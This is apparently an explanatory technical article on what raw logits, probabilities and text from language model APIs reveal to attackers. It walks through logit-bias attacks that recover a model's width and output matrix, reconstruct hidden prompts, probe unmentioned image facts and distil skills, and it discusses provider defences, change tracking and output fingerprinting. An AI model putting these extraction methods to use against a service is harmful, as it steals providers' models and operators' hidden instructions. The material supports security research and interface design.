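In some cases, no method can find the constant within the limit. Suppose the logits are in BF16 and the largest is 400. Biases of up to 100 can move it anywhere from 300 to 500. That range lies between 256 and 512, where the spacing between BF16 numbers stays the same. Chen and Gong prove that if we subtract 2 from every logit (rounding to BF16 where necessary), no series of permitted queries can reveal the difference.

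These results show that ordinary serving software can leak the constant, but not how often commercial services leak it. To find out, an outsider would first have to determine how each service adds biases, how precise those biases can be and whether the service's logits are stable.

### Predicting the constant for new prompts

After recovering the constant for enough prompts, a user can sometimes calculate it for new prompts from relative logits alone. If the all-ones vector is not in the column space of W and W has no redundant columns, the relative logits determine h, which determines the average logit. The missing constant is then a fixed linear function of the relative logits, which the user can learn from those examples.

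Chen and Gong tested this on TinyStories-260K, a very small model with a vocabulary of 512 tokens and a hidden state of 64 numbers. They used three sets of random prompts, each with 96 or 192 prompts for learning the function and 16 or 32 for testing it. For every learning prompt, they recovered all the relative logits and one true logit from generated tokens alone.

On the 64 test prompts, the typical error in the predicted average logit was less than one millionth. Guessing the average from the learning prompts gave typical errors of 0.9 to 1.2, so the constant did vary considerably between prompts. The predictions used no true logits from the test prompts. (The researchers recovered those separately, to check the results.)

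The learned function also supplies the shared part of the output matrix that can't be determined from probabilities. Without that part, the reconstructed matrix had a typical error of 0.189 per entry, even after the researchers matched its coordinates to the original's. Including it reduced the total error to a few millionths of the matrix's size.

Each learning prompt took about 14,300 generated tokens. Most were used to recover the relative logits, and only about 260 to find the true logit. Recovering the relative logits would take far more tokens with a vocabulary of 100,000, and Chen and Gong haven't tested the full procedure on a model with a vocabulary that large.

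### What "unrecoverable" means

The proof that softmax hides the constant assumes a reader who has the exact probabilities and knows nothing else. More computing power doesn't help that reader, because every logit vector on a line gives the same probabilities. Additional knowledge restricts where on the line the true logits can be. Knowing a suitable output matrix leaves one possible point, knowing the length of the hidden state may leave two, and knowing the number format may leave dozens.

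The constant can't be recovered from ideal probabilities alone, but it can sometimes be recovered with side information. Anyone who claims to have recovered a model's raw logits should therefore specify what other information they used to determine the constant. If they used none, they recovered only relative logits and chose the constant themselves.

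## What raw logits, probabilities and text each reveal to an attacker

People who recover logits from a commercial model usually want them in order to obtain something else, such as the model's size, part of its weights, someone else's prompt, the contents of an image, or a skill that the developer paid to train. Raw logits contain at least as much information as probabilities, and probabilities at least as much as text, but how much the difference matters depends on what the attacker wants.

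Few commercial services return complete probabilities. *Beyond Indistinguishability* (Liu, Evans and Xiong, 2026) lists GPT-5 and Claude as returning none, Azure's OpenAI service as returning the top five, and GPT-4 and Gemini as returning the top 20. If a service also accepts a logit bias, though, an attacker can recover all the relative logits through repeated queries.

### The width of a model

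A model's width, d, is the number of entries in its final hidden state. Width usually rises with the total number of parameters, which developers of commercial models often keep secret.

An attacker can find d by collecting logit vectors for many prompts and counting how many are independent, meaning that none is a weighted sum of the others. To see why this works, put the logit vectors side by side as the columns of a matrix Q, and the matching hidden states as the columns of a matrix H. Each logit vector is W times a hidden state, so

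Q = WH

The rank of a matrix is the number of linearly independent columns it has. The rank of a product can't exceed the rank of either factor, and W has only d columns, so the rank of Q is at most d no matter how many prompts the attacker tries. It equals d if W and H both have rank d. For H, this requires at least d prompts with sufficiently varied hidden states.

In the soup model, the "too" and "fridge" prompts give logits of (5, 3, 1) and (0, 1, 2), which are linearly independent. A third prompt might give (5, 4, 3), the sum of the first two. Any further prompt would also give a weighted sum of those two vectors, so the model's width is 2.

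Real logits contain rounding errors, which make every new vector look slightly independent of the others. *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* therefore uses the singular values of Q, which measure how far the logit vectors extend in each of several perpendicular directions. The first d values are much larger than the rest, so the attacker finds d by looking for the biggest relative drop from one value to the next.

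On five of six open models, this method gave the right width or missed it by one. The exception was GPT-2 Small, whose width is 768 but was measured as 757. Its hidden states have very small components in about a dozen directions, and rounding at the model's default precision hid most of those directions. In 64-bit arithmetic, all 768 directions appeared.

The attacker doesn't need logits for the whole vocabulary, because a matrix of logits for slightly more than d tokens normally has the same rank as the full matrix. With a width d of 4,096 and a vocabulary of 100,000, measuring 4,100 tokens on 4,100 prompts takes about 17 million logits instead of 410 million.

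### When centring costs a dimension

Probabilities give only centred logits. Centring the logits is the same as centring W, so an attacker with probabilities measures the rank of the centred matrix. A vector becomes zero after centring only if all its entries are equal. Centring therefore lowers the rank by one if the column space of W contains the all-ones vector, and otherwise leaves it unchanged. (This is also the condition that decides whether someone who knows W can calculate the missing constant.)

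Centring the logits from the original soup matrix loses a dimension. The three centred vectors are (2, 0, −2), (−1, 0, 1) and (1, 0, −1), which are all multiples of one another, so an attacker would conclude that the width is 1. With the alternative matrix M, the hidden states for the "too" and "fridge" prompts give centred logits of (2, 0, −2) and (0.67, 1.67, −2.33). These are linearly independent, so the attacker would correctly find a width of 2. Finlayson and colleagues state that a model's probabilities occupy d dimensions, which is true for M but not for the original matrix.

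Leaving the log-probabilities uncentred doesn't solve the problem, because the normaliser generally makes their rank one higher than the centred rank, whichever matrix the model has. But widths are usually multiples of 64, so an attacker can easily spot an error of one.

An attacker can tell whether a model uses LayerNorm or RMSNorm by averaging its logits over prompts instead of tokens. LayerNorm subtracts the mean of the hidden state's entries before rescaling them, while RMSNorm only rescales them. The subtraction confines the hidden states to d − 1 dimensions, but a learned bias added afterwards usually restores the missing dimension. Subtracting the average logit vector over all prompts cancels this bias, so the rank of the logit matrix falls by one for LayerNorm but not for RMSNorm. The test correctly identified the method in GPT-2, Pythia and LLaMA, and it detected LayerNorm in OpenAI's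 commercial models ada and babbage from log-probabilities.

### The output matrix

The same logit vectors reveal most of the output matrix. In the soup example, putting the first two side by side gives a matrix with the rows (5, 0), (3, 1) and (1, 2). This is W multiplied by the two hidden states, so it describes each token in different coordinates from the original rows, (2, 1), (1, 1) and (0, 1). It would work just as well in a model whose hidden states used the new coordinates. In general, for any invertible d × d matrix G,

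Wh = (WG)(G⁻¹h)

Raw logits therefore determine WG for some unknown G, but not W itself. *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* proves that no number of queries can remove this uncertainty completely, because a transformer's other layers can compensate for the change of coordinates. Normalisation layers limit G to rotations and reflections, which halves the number of unknowns to about d²/2. However, the researchers had no efficient algorithm that used this restriction.

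Most of the matrix W is still determined, because in a model the size of Llama 3 70B, W has about 1.05 billion entries and G has only 67 million.

Probabilities reveal slightly less than raw logits, because adding the same vector to every row of W leaves the probabilities unchanged. They give only the centred form, CWG, where C subtracts the average row from every row. In the Llama 3 example, the missing average row has 8,192 entries. An attacker doesn't need it to copy the model's predictions, but it matters to someone who wants the weights themselves or a confidence score that depends on the level of the logits.

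An attacker could, in principle, recover W exactly if the developer stores the weights at low precision (4 or 8 bits each), because only one choice of G should then produce a matrix made up entirely of permitted values. Finding that G is NP-hard in general, but particular matrices might be easier.

### Extractions from commercial and small models

The researchers behind the 2024 paper tested these attacks on five OpenAI models, using the log-probabilities and logit bias that the company's interface then offered:

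| Model | Width | Cost of finding the width | Error in the extracted matrix | Cost of the matrix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | 0.0005 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | 0.0007 | $12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | Not extracted | $12 (estimate) |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct | Withheld | $200 | Not extracted | $2,000 (estimate) |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo 1106 | Withheld | $800 | Not extracted | $8,000 (estimate) |

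The error is the typical difference between an entry of the extracted matrix and the matching entry of the true matrix, after choosing the G that best aligns the two matrices. In tests on open models, a randomly initialised matrix had an error of about 0.02.

OpenAI gave permission for the experiments and confirmed that all five widths were right, but asked the researchers not to publish the two for GPT-3.5. The researchers deleted the data afterwards. Finlayson and colleagues, working on a similar method at the same time, published their own estimate of about 4,096 for GPT-3.5 Turbo.

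The researchers who worked with OpenAI saw no immediate practical consequences of learning this one layer, and no obvious way to extend the method to earlier layers, which aren't linear.

In a 2026 experiment on TinyStories-260K, Chen and Gong extracted the model's 512-by-64 output matrix from generated tokens alone. They gave their program no information about the width. With 64 prompts or fewer, it gave a wrong answer or none, but with 72 it found the right width on all three sets of prompts. The full extraction took about 1.37 million generated tokens with 96 prompts and 2.74 million with 192. Doubling the prompts on one set cut the error from 2.75 to 1.19 millionths of the matrix's size.

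Chen and Gong also recovered the missing constants, so they obtained WG instead of only CWG. Recovering each relative logit took about 27 tokens. At that rate, attacking a model with a vocabulary of 100,000 and a width of 4,096 would take about 11 billion tokens. The most efficient text-only method from 2024, at 3.7 queries per logit, would take about 1.5 billion queries, with lower precision.

### Hidden prompts

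Companies that build products on language models often add instructions that their users can't see. Prompt inversion means trying to reconstruct this hidden text from the model's outputs. Probabilities can help because they depend on the whole context. Even if a reply starts with an uninformative word, the probabilities of the other possible first words may suggest what the prompt was about.

In 2023, Morris and colleagues introduced logit-to-text (L2T), a method for recovering a prompt from the complete distribution for the first token of the reply. A separate model, the inverter, learns to do this from many examples. But some details of a prompt may affect only later parts of the reply.

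*Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions* therefore uses a series of distributions. Its method, PILS, has four steps:

1. Give the target model about two million known prompts and record its log-probabilities as it writes each reply.
2. At each token of the reply, keep the log-ratios for a random set of about d + 100 vocabulary tokens. These are normally enough to determine the hidden state, up to a change of coordinates.
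3. Train an inverter, based on the language model T5, to produce the prompt from the series of log-ratios.
4. Collect the same log-ratios from a reply to a hidden prompt, and run the inverter on them.

PILS can cover a long series of reply tokens because it keeps so few vocabulary tokens. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, L2T needs about 100,000 log-probabilities to cover one token of the reply. PILS needs about 4,600 per token, so it can cover 21 tokens with fewer log-probabilities in total.

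The table shows how many prompts each method recovered exactly from two versions of Llama 2 7B, the base model and one trained for chat. The general instructions were similar to the inverter's training data, while the coding requests came from a different dataset.

| Method | Output used | Chat model, instructions | Chat model, coding | Base model, instructions | Base model, coding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
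| Best prompting attack | Text | 0% | 0% | 36.5% | 61.5% |
| Output-to-prompt | Text | 21.1% | 16.9% | 41.0% | Not reported |
| L2T | One distribution | 17.0% | 2.5% | 26.6% | 10.5% |
| PILS | 32 distributions | 47.0% | 59.6% | 51.2% | 48.1% |

In a prompting attack, the attacker tries to make the model reveal the hidden text in its reply. This attack never recovered an exact prompt from the chat model, but it beat PILS on the base model's coding requests. The researchers attribute the latter result to the base model's tendency to repeat its context word for word. Output-to-prompt, which trains an inverter on generated text, did better than L2T in every comparison in the table. Text can therefore reveal more about a prompt than the complete probabilities for a single token.

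Most of PILS's advantage comes from using more of the reply. With one distribution, PILS recovered 24.3% of the chat model's instructions, not far above L2T. One inverter trained on 16 distributions per reply recovered 23.4% of the coding requests when given 16 and 56.7% when given 32. With 64, the best inverter reached 60.5%.

Success also varied widely with the kind of prompt. On a third dataset, which contained conversational requests, PILS recovered at most 13.0% of the requests from the chat model. The best prompting attack recovered 64.5% of them from the base model. Llama 3 Instruct was harder to invert than the Llama 2 chat model, with exact recovery rates of 32.6% for instructions, 21.6% for coding and 5.1% for conversation. The researchers suggest this may be because it was trained more thoroughly in safety and following instructions.

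The constant that softmax removes hardly matters for this attack, since raw logits would add at most one number for each token of the reply. The attacker's main difficulty is getting thousands of log-probabilities per token from a conversation that contains the hidden prompt. Doing so usually requires a logit bias.

### Facts about the input

A model's scores can also reveal details of its input that don't appear in its answer. In the Apple study *What do your logits know?*, Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues (2026) tested three models that accept images. They showed each model a picture, asked whether it contained a certain object, such as a blue sphere, and requested a one-word reply. They then trained linear classifiers, called probes, to predict other facts about the picture from the logits for the first token of the reply.

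One set of pictures consisted of computer-generated scenes with three to ten objects of different colours, shapes, materials and sizes. For Llama-3.2-11B, the probes identified the properties of the object in the question with these accuracies:

| Scores available to the probe | Colour | Shape | Material | Size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance | 12% | 33% | 50% | 50% |
| 2 logits ("Yes" and "No") | 14% | 37% | 51% | 55% |
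| About 40 logits | 60% | 90% | 60% | 67% |
| About 600 logits | 78% | 100% | 76% | 81% |
| Top 20 only | 36% | 62% | 60% | 66% |
| Best hidden state | 78% | 100% | 78% | 83% |

Probes given about 600 logits did almost as well as probes given the model's internal state. In the rows for 40 and 600 logits, each probe used the same set of tokens for every picture. The top-20 row simulates a commercial interface, where the listed tokens can change from one reply to the next. The researchers gave each unlisted token the lowest logit on the list.

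These figures combine properties that the question mentioned, such as the colour in a question about a blue sphere, with others that it didn't, such as the sphere's size. It isn't surprising that the scores reveal the mentioned properties. When Fedzechkina and colleagues separated the two kinds, the probes could also identify unmentioned properties with high accuracy from about 20 fixed logits, though less accurately than mentioned ones.

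A top-20 list revealed much less about the rest of the picture. Across the three models, probes for the colours, shapes, materials and sizes of other objects were right 50–57% of the time, where chance was 50%. The researchers also tested whether the scores revealed the presence of a person in ordinary photographs when the question was about something else. Accuracy was 90–92% with several hundred logits, but only 58–62% with a top-20 list.

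An attacker would need the scores for someone else's picture and examples from the same model to train a probe. In a test on two of the tasks, probes did better than chance with only 100 examples, and their performance began to level off at around 5,000.

Fedzechkina and colleagues note that repeated sampling could expose the same information without any scores. That would be slow for questions like these, because "Yes" and "No" have nearly all the probability, so other tokens would rarely be sampled.

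The probes used raw logits, whereas commercial interfaces normally return log-probabilities. Some of the information could therefore have come from the overall level of the logits, which log-probabilities don't preserve. In an earlier experiment on image classifiers, this level changed with an image's brightness. Subtracting each vector's largest logit from all its entries before training the probes would show how much the level contributed.

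### Copying an ability

Distillation trains one model, the student, to imitate another, the teacher. Nie and colleagues used the same maths model as a teacher that they had used to measure the ambiguity of top-K outputs. Extra training had raised this model's accuracy on grade-school problems from 4.0% to 44.6%. They started each student from the same base model and measured how much of that 40.6-point gain it acquired.

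| Teacher output | Training material | Student's accuracy | Share of the gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Wikipedia text | 7.4% | 8.4% |
| Complete logits | Wikipedia text | 10.2% | 15.3% |
| Top-K scores | Maths prompts | 8.8% | 11.8% |
| Complete logits | Maths prompts | 26.9% | 56.5% |
| 2,000 written solutions | Maths prompts | 43.0% | 96.1% |

The student trained on top-K scores did little better than one trained on Wikipedia text without a teacher. Complete logits were far more useful than top-K scores, but ordinary text generated by the teacher also transferred almost all of its skill.

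This doesn't mean that text contains more information than logits, because in the logit experiments the student saw the teacher's scores only for the prompts, not for solutions the teacher had written. An attacker with complete logits could have the teacher write solutions one token at a time and record the scores at each step. Nie and colleagues treat that as equivalent to having the generated text. For an operator, the more important result is that hiding the scores does little to protect a skill if the service still returns worked solutions.

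The students' distributions were often very close to the teacher's even when the students were much worse at maths. The student trained on complete logits for Wikipedia text closed 97% of the KL divergence gap to the teacher on similar text, but acquired only 15% of the maths skill. KL divergence averages over every position in a text, and most positions have little to do with solving a maths problem.

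Suppose a solution has 1,000 tokens, and ten of them decide whether it is right. At each of those ten, the teacher chooses correctly with probability 0.9 and the student with probability 0.5, and they agree perfectly everywhere else. The average KL divergence is only about 0.004, but the teacher gets all ten right 35% of the time and the student 0.1% of the time. Once a real student makes a mistake, it also has to continue from reasoning that may be unlike anything in its training data.

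A student can also acquire a skill without closely matching the teacher's distribution. One student that learned from the top-K scores for Wikipedia text ended up further from the teacher's distribution than the student with no teacher, yet it acquired 27.8% of the skill. In a related experiment, the same training method matched the teacher's most likely token 81.0% of the time, compared with 75.9% for a method with a lower KL divergence. This may explain the result, because the maths test always used the student's most likely token, so errors among unlikely tokens didn't affect the score.

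The results also depend on the skill. When the researchers repeated the experiment with a teacher trained to write short programs, training on top-K scores transferred 46.3% of the gain and training on complete logits transferred 44.4%, so the hidden scores made no clear difference. Training on generated programs transferred the full gain. In both experiments, the student and teacher shared an architecture and a base model, which probably made copying easier than it would be for an outsider.

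### Learning a whole model from its logits

Distillation does not guarantee an accurate copy. *Provably Learning from Modern Language Models via Low Logit Rank* (Golowich, Liu and Shetty, 2025) proves that an efficient algorithm can learn a close copy of a model if its logits have low-rank structure.

A model's centred logits can be arranged in a table with a row for every possible opening of a text, such as "The soup". Each column pairs a continuation, such as "is too", with a possible next token, such as "hot". The entry for this example is the centred logit of "hot" after "The soup is too". A model has logit rank r if no such table has a rank above r. Every row is then a weighted sum of at most r basic rows, and each row contains everything needed to continue its opening.

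This condition is stronger than the low rank of the output matrix, which limits only the logits for the next token, because the same weights have to work for every continuation. It also does not depend on the missing constant, since the entries are centred.

The theorem also covers models that have this structure only approximately. The algorithm produces a distribution over whole texts whose total variation distance from the model's distribution is at most a polynomial in the approximation error, the rank, the vocabulary size and the text length. The running time and number of queries are also polynomial.

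The algorithm must be able to submit any sequence of tokens and receive the log-probability of every possible next token. Random samples of the model's text are probably not enough for such a general guarantee, because even a model of logit rank 2 can encode the noisy parity problem. The task in that problem is to find a hidden rule about whether certain bits add up to an odd or even number, using examples that are sometimes wrong. Computer scientists widely believe that it has no efficient solution. Distillation from text has still succeeded, but there the student already shared the teacher's base model and had to learn only one skill.

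Real models don't yet meet the theorem's conditions, which require the approximation error to fall at least as fast as 1/rᶜ, where r is the rank and C is a sufficiently large constant. When Golowich and colleagues measured the open model OLMo2-1B, the error fell roughly as 1/r⁰·¹, so halving it takes about 1,000 times the rank. They also ran a simplified version of the algorithm on the small model TinyStories-8M, and at rank 4,000 the copy wrote readable but sometimes odd stories.

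### Comparing access levels

The table compares what an attacker can learn from each kind of output. The "raw logits" and "complete probabilities" columns differ clearly only for the output matrix, where the missing constant prevents an attacker from recovering the average row. G is the unknown change of coordinates, and C subtracts the average row.

| Target | Raw logits | Complete probabilities | Top-K log-probabilities | Text alone |
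|---|---|---|---|---|
| Width | Yes | Yes, but sometimes one too low | As for complete probabilities, if a logit bias is available | The same, with more queries |
| Output matrix | WG | CWG | CWG, with a logit bias | CWG with a logit bias, or WG if rounding reveals the constant |
| Hidden prompt | Little more than probabilities | Up to 60% exact for a chat model | Needs a logit bias to measure enough tokens | 0–65% exact, depending on the model, prompts and attack |
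| Unmentioned facts about an image | Many, from several hundred tokens | Probably similar, but not tested separately | Some about the object in the question, few about the rest | Little beyond the answer, without very many samples |
| Maths skill | As for complete probabilities | 56% of the gain from prompts alone | 12% from prompts alone | 96% from written solutions |

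## Deciding what an interface should reveal

A provider can make its model harder to study by showing fewer scores, giving users less control over the logits or answering fewer queries. Each restriction also affects honest users, some of whom rely on log-probabilities to check that the provider is still running the same model.

### Showing fewer scores

The crudest restriction is to return only text. No one can then calculate relative logits from a single response or search the log-probabilities for traces of a number format. But if users can still set a logit bias, they can recover the relative logits with about fifteen times as many queries. Hiding log-probabilities also does little to stop a competitor from copying a skill, since written solutions are enough. Honest users lose a cheap way to rank possible answers or measure confidence, and have to pay for repeated samples instead.

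A milder option is to list fewer log-probabilities in each response. With a bias and one reference token, recovering a distribution over 100,000 tokens takes about 5,300 queries if each response lists 20 log-probabilities, 25,000 if it lists five and 100,000 if it lists two. A shorter list therefore slows an attacker down but doesn't stop the attack. It matters more when there is no bias, because the list is then the only direct way to see the distribution. A shorter list also makes the interface less useful to people who need the probabilities of particular tokens, like the researchers who wanted those of six rating digits and found some missing from a list of 20.

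### Restricting the logit bias

Removing the logit bias setting would stop every attack in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*. Some users need it, though, to keep a model's output within a fixed format or to imitate fine-tuning by shifting the model's choices. Other settings, including unrestricted temperature and top-k, could also leak logits over many queries.

The paper suggests a block-list as a compromise, letting users ban tokens but not promote them. That would stop the paper's own attacks. But if the interface computes log-probabilities after applying the ban, users can still reveal hidden tokens by banning more likely ones. Suppose the soup interface lists two tokens. At first it shows "hot" at −0.143 and "salty" at −2.143, a gap of 2. With "hot" banned, it shows "salty" at −0.127 and "cold" at −2.127, another gap of 2, and the user now has all the relative logits. Limiting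 the block-list's length would help. A user who could ban 300 tokens and see 20 could reach only the 320 most likely tokens, too few to find the width of a large model.

A provider can also allow a bias or log-probabilities, but not both in the same query. *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* estimates that its attack is ten times cheaper when both are available. OpenAI set a precedent in 2023 when it stopped users from combining log-probabilities with "echo", a setting that had let them see scores for the tokens of their own prompt. Forbidding queries that combine a bias with log-probabilities does not prevent the text-only attack, and it stops users who constrain a model's answers from seeing how likely each permitted answer was.

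Another option is to keep both features but report log-probabilities from before the bias, as vLLM does by default. If a user adds 5 to the logit of "cold", the model returns "cold", but the list still shows "hot" and "salty" with their original values. This hides the log-probability of "cold" only if the interface also withholds the score of the token it returns. OpenAI's log-probability option, for example, returns a score for each output token. If that score came from before the bias, the user would see the exact value for "cold", −4.143, without needing a reference token. The user could then recover the whole distribution with one query per token by forcing the model to return each token in turn. Reporting values from before the bias also means users can't see the probabilities that produced their text.

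### Noise, decoys and query limits

Adding random noise to the logits makes every recovery method less accurate, but it also makes the scores less useful to everyone else. If the noise changes with each request, an attacker can reduce it by averaging the results of repeated requests. Averaging 100 repeats reduces an error of 0.1 to 0.01. The 2024 researchers therefore tested noise that stays the same whenever a user repeats a prompt, and their extracted matrices became less accurate as they added more of it. Compressing the weights doesn't add enough noise to stop their attack, which found the same width for LLaMA 7B in the same number of queries whether the weights were stored in 4, 8 or 16 bits. The format search depends on exact values, so much less noise is enough to defeat it.

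"Stealing Part of a Production Language Model" also describes ways to change the model instead of the interface. One method adds columns to the output matrix and feeds them random numbers small enough to have little effect on predictions. This made GPT-2 Small, whose width is 768, look like a model of width 1,024. Another method puts a nonlinear step between two final layers, so that the logits no longer have low rank. For a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, the last layer alone would then need more than 10 billion weights.

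The attack needs at least d logits from each prompt, where d is the model's width, so a provider could try to prevent it by limiting queries. If each response includes five log-probabilities, a provider that wanted to hide any width up to 4,096 could allow about 819 queries with a bias for each prompt. The limit can't depend on the model's real width, or it would reveal that width. Because an attacker could spread the queries over many accounts, the provider would also have to pool records across customers, which creates a privacy risk. Providers could avoid a fixed limit by using systems that look for suspicious patterns of queries, but attackers have often found ways around such systems.

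### Subtracting the largest logit before the bias

An interface that keeps the logit bias can leak the constant that softmax removes, because the rounding of a logit plus a bias depends on the size of the sum. To fix this, Chen and Gong propose subtracting the largest logit from all the logits before adding any bias.

In their example, a user can distinguish the logits (30, 28) from (29.875, 27.875) with a carefully chosen bias. After the subtraction, both pairs become (0, −2), so any bias leads to the same sums, rounding and token for both. The fix hides only the shared constant, because the user can still measure the gap of 2.

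Standard softmax code already does this subtraction, but that doesn't help if it happens after the server adds the bias. By then the server has rounded the sums, and subtracting the same number from all of them doesn't change which is largest.

Chen and Gong prove that the fix works under two conditions. The stored logit vectors must differ by exactly the same number in every entry, and everything the user sees afterwards must depend on the logits only through the subtracted values. The first condition can fail if the computer rounds a shift. In FP32, 1 and 1 − 2⁻²⁴ are different numbers, but they round to the same number after we add 2²⁴ to both. Subtraction therefore gives (0, −2⁻²⁴) for the original pair and (0, 0) for the shifted one.

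A repetition penalty can break the second condition. If the server applies the usual penalty to raw logits and then subtracts the largest, the choice of token still depends on the constant. If it subtracts first, the soup logits become (0, −2, −4), and the penalty never changes the top token's logit because multiplying or dividing 0 leaves it at 0. Applying the penalty to log-probabilities avoids both problems.

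Chen and Gong tested this on stored logits from two small models. They made copies of each logit vector that differed only by a constant added to every logit, then compared the tokens returned under the same biases. The tokens differed in 2,578 of 38,968 comparisons. Subtracting the maximum logit before adding the bias eliminated these differences, while subtracting it afterwards left all 2,578.

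Ordinary users would hardly notice the change. In tests with 9,216 random biases, it never altered which token the model chose, although the biases themselves changed the model's first choice 1,776 times. The researchers then tried 3,168 biases placed almost exactly where two tokens tie, and the change altered the token in 369 cases. In all of these, rounding had originally produced a tie, which the subtraction broke.

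### What OpenAI, Google and Anthropic return

In early 2024, OpenAI's interface returned five log-probabilities per token and let users bias up to 300 tokens at once. According to *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, OpenAI and Google changed their interfaces in response to its attack. By 2025, Finlayson and colleagues described OpenAI as the only major commercial provider that still provided log-probabilities, and only for a few models.

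For *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025), Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues sent a request to every model on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to more than 60 providers. An endpoint is a particular model at a particular provider. Of the 710 endpoints that responded, 164 (23%) returned log-probabilities. Most of these returned 20 per token, but xAI returned eight, and Azure and Fireworks returned five.

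OpenAI's current rules on log-probabilities depend on the model and on whether it reasons before answering. The entry for 3 September 2026 in OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026) states that GPT-6 Astra doesn't support log-probabilities. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* tells developers to remove log-probability settings unless the reasoning effort is "none". GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol don't offer the "none" setting, but three other models do.

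For the GPT-5 models, the best evidence comes from tests that developers reported in *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a thread on OpenAI's forum. The tests date from March 2026 or later, since they include GPT-5.4. With reasoning off, developers could get the log-probability of the chosen token, but asking for two or more alternatives often caused a server error. One developer later got 20 alternatives from GPT-5.4, but the same request failed on GPT-5.4 mini.

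| OpenAI model | Log-probabilities | As of |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 | Up to 20 per token | 2025 |
| GPT-5.1 | With reasoning off, at least five per token | March 2026 or later |
| GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 | With reasoning off, the chosen token, and alternatives unreliably | March 2026 or later |
| GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna, GPT-6.1 Terra | Apparently allowed with reasoning off | November 2026 |
| GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol | None | November 2026 |
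| GPT-6.2 Astra, GPT-6.2 Sol | Not mentioned in the release entry | 17 November 2026 |

OpenAI's API reference still describes a logit bias and log probabilities for up to 20 tokens, though support varies by model. OpenAI has also set a shutdown date of 23 October 2026 for GPT-4, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4.1 nano, which are among the models with the fullest access.

The evidence on Anthropic and Google comes from other researchers, and it conflicts on Gemini. Liu and colleagues' 2026 list shows no log-probabilities for Claude and 20 per token for Gemini. But the 2026 post on the format search, which used scores from Gemini 2.0 Flash, states that no current frontier model from OpenAI, Google or Anthropic still exposes log-probabilities. Both accounts of Gemini can be true if older versions exposed them and newer ones don't. The post's claim fits OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra but seems too broad for the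 smaller GPT-6 models.

The same post attributes the withdrawal of log-probabilities to known attacks. OpenAI's changelog and guide state the new limits without giving a reason.

### Detecting unannounced changes

People who build on a model, or publish research about it, usually assume that it will stay the same. A provider might nevertheless compress it, retrain it or change the software that runs it without telling anyone. Chauvin and colleagues, whose paper appeared at the ICLR 2026 conference, use log-probabilities to detect such changes:

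1. They send the prompt "x", ask for one token and record the log-probabilities in the response.
2. They repeat this to build up two sets of responses, for example from before and after a suspected change. If a token is missing from one list, they give it the lowest log-probability on that list.
3. They average each token's log-probability within each set, and then average the absolute differences between the two sets.
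4. They shuffle all the responses into two random groups many times. If random groups rarely differ as much as the real ones did, the model has probably changed.

For example, if the average for "hot" moves from −0.14 to −0.20 and the average for "salty" from −2.14 to −1.80, the differences are 0.06 and 0.34, and the score is 0.20. The shuffling is necessary because log-probabilities vary slightly even between identical requests. A shift common to all logits doesn't affect the score because it doesn't change the log-probabilities.

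To test the method, the researchers made 58 altered versions of each of five open models by fine-tuning them, deleting weights or adding noise. They compared the method with a test based on the wording of replies and one that checks answers to algebra questions. The table gives each method's AUROC for telling changed models from unchanged ones.

| Method | AUROC | Tokens per test | Cost of hourly checks for a year |
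|---|---|---|---|
| Log-probabilities | 91.5% | 48 | $0.14 |
| Algebra questions | 87.8% | About 220,000 | $332 |
| Wording of replies | 67.0% | About 49,000 | $146 |

The cost difference is more certain than the accuracy difference between the top two methods, because their accuracy confidence intervals overlap widely. But log-probabilities were much better at revealing small changes. They reliably detected the deletion of one weight in 1,024, while the algebra questions required deleting one in 16 and the wording test required deleting half. All three methods had difficulty detecting LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that makes much smaller changes. In one model, a single LoRA step moved the weights about 3,000 times less than a step of ordinary fine-tuning.

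Chauvin and colleagues then checked 189 commercial endpoints every hour for more than four months. To avoid false alarms, they counted a change only if the score was at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average and large in absolute terms. They found 37 suspected changes across seven providers, and none in OpenAI's 19 endpoints. When they asked some providers about earlier suspected changes, Lambda and Nebius declined to give details, though Nebius added that it makes changes regularly. xAI and Fireworks didn't reply.

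Of the 37 changes, 34 affected open-weight models, so users can't learn what a hosting company is running today just by downloading a model's public weights. Open-weight models also made up most of the endpoints, so the count doesn't show that they change more often than other models.

An alarm doesn't reveal the cause, which might be a harmless software update. In one case the probabilities stayed the same and only the tokens' text changed, probably because of a superficial change to the tokenizer. A provider could also evade the test by recognising the prompt "x" and replaying old scores, though varying the prompt would make that harder. On 24 September 2025, OpenAI began requiring at least 16 output tokens from GPT-4.1 models reached through OpenRouter, but not through its own interface. This makes each check through OpenRouter more expensive.

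### Tying an output to a model

Tracking log-probabilities can show that a model has changed, but not which model produced a particular output. Finlayson and colleagues propose a way to identify the source model, based on the fact that in nearly every model, normalisation gives the final hidden state a fixed length.

All possible hidden states therefore lie on a sphere (ignoring any learned scaling and offset). The output matrix stretches and rotates this sphere into an ellipsoid, and every centred logit vector the model produces lies on the ellipsoid's surface. Different models have different ellipsoids. Someone who knows a model's final layer can centre the log-probabilities, undo the matrix and check whether the result has the right length. The missing constant doesn't matter because centring removes it.

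The soup model with the matrix M shows how this works. Suppose its hidden states always have length √5, or about 2.24. Centred logits of (2, 0, −2) lead back to the hidden state (2, 1), which has the right length. Centred logits of (3, 0, −3) lead back to (3, 1.5), whose length is 3.35, so this model can't have produced them. (It could have if the temperature was 2/3, which multiplies every logit by 1.5. The checker has to know the temperature.)

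Finlayson and colleagues tested outputs from four open models, including Llama 3.1 and Qwen 3 8B. The model that produced the output was always the closest match, by several orders of magnitude. The method even distinguished the final version of Olmo 2 from the last checkpoint before it.

Forging an output means finding a new point on the ellipsoid without knowing the final layer. The only known way is to collect enough genuine outputs to work out the whole ellipsoid, and the number required grows with the square of the width:

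| Model | Outputs needed | Cost of collecting them |
|---|---|---|
| babbage-002 | 1.2 million | $1,056 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 10.8 million | About $151,000 |
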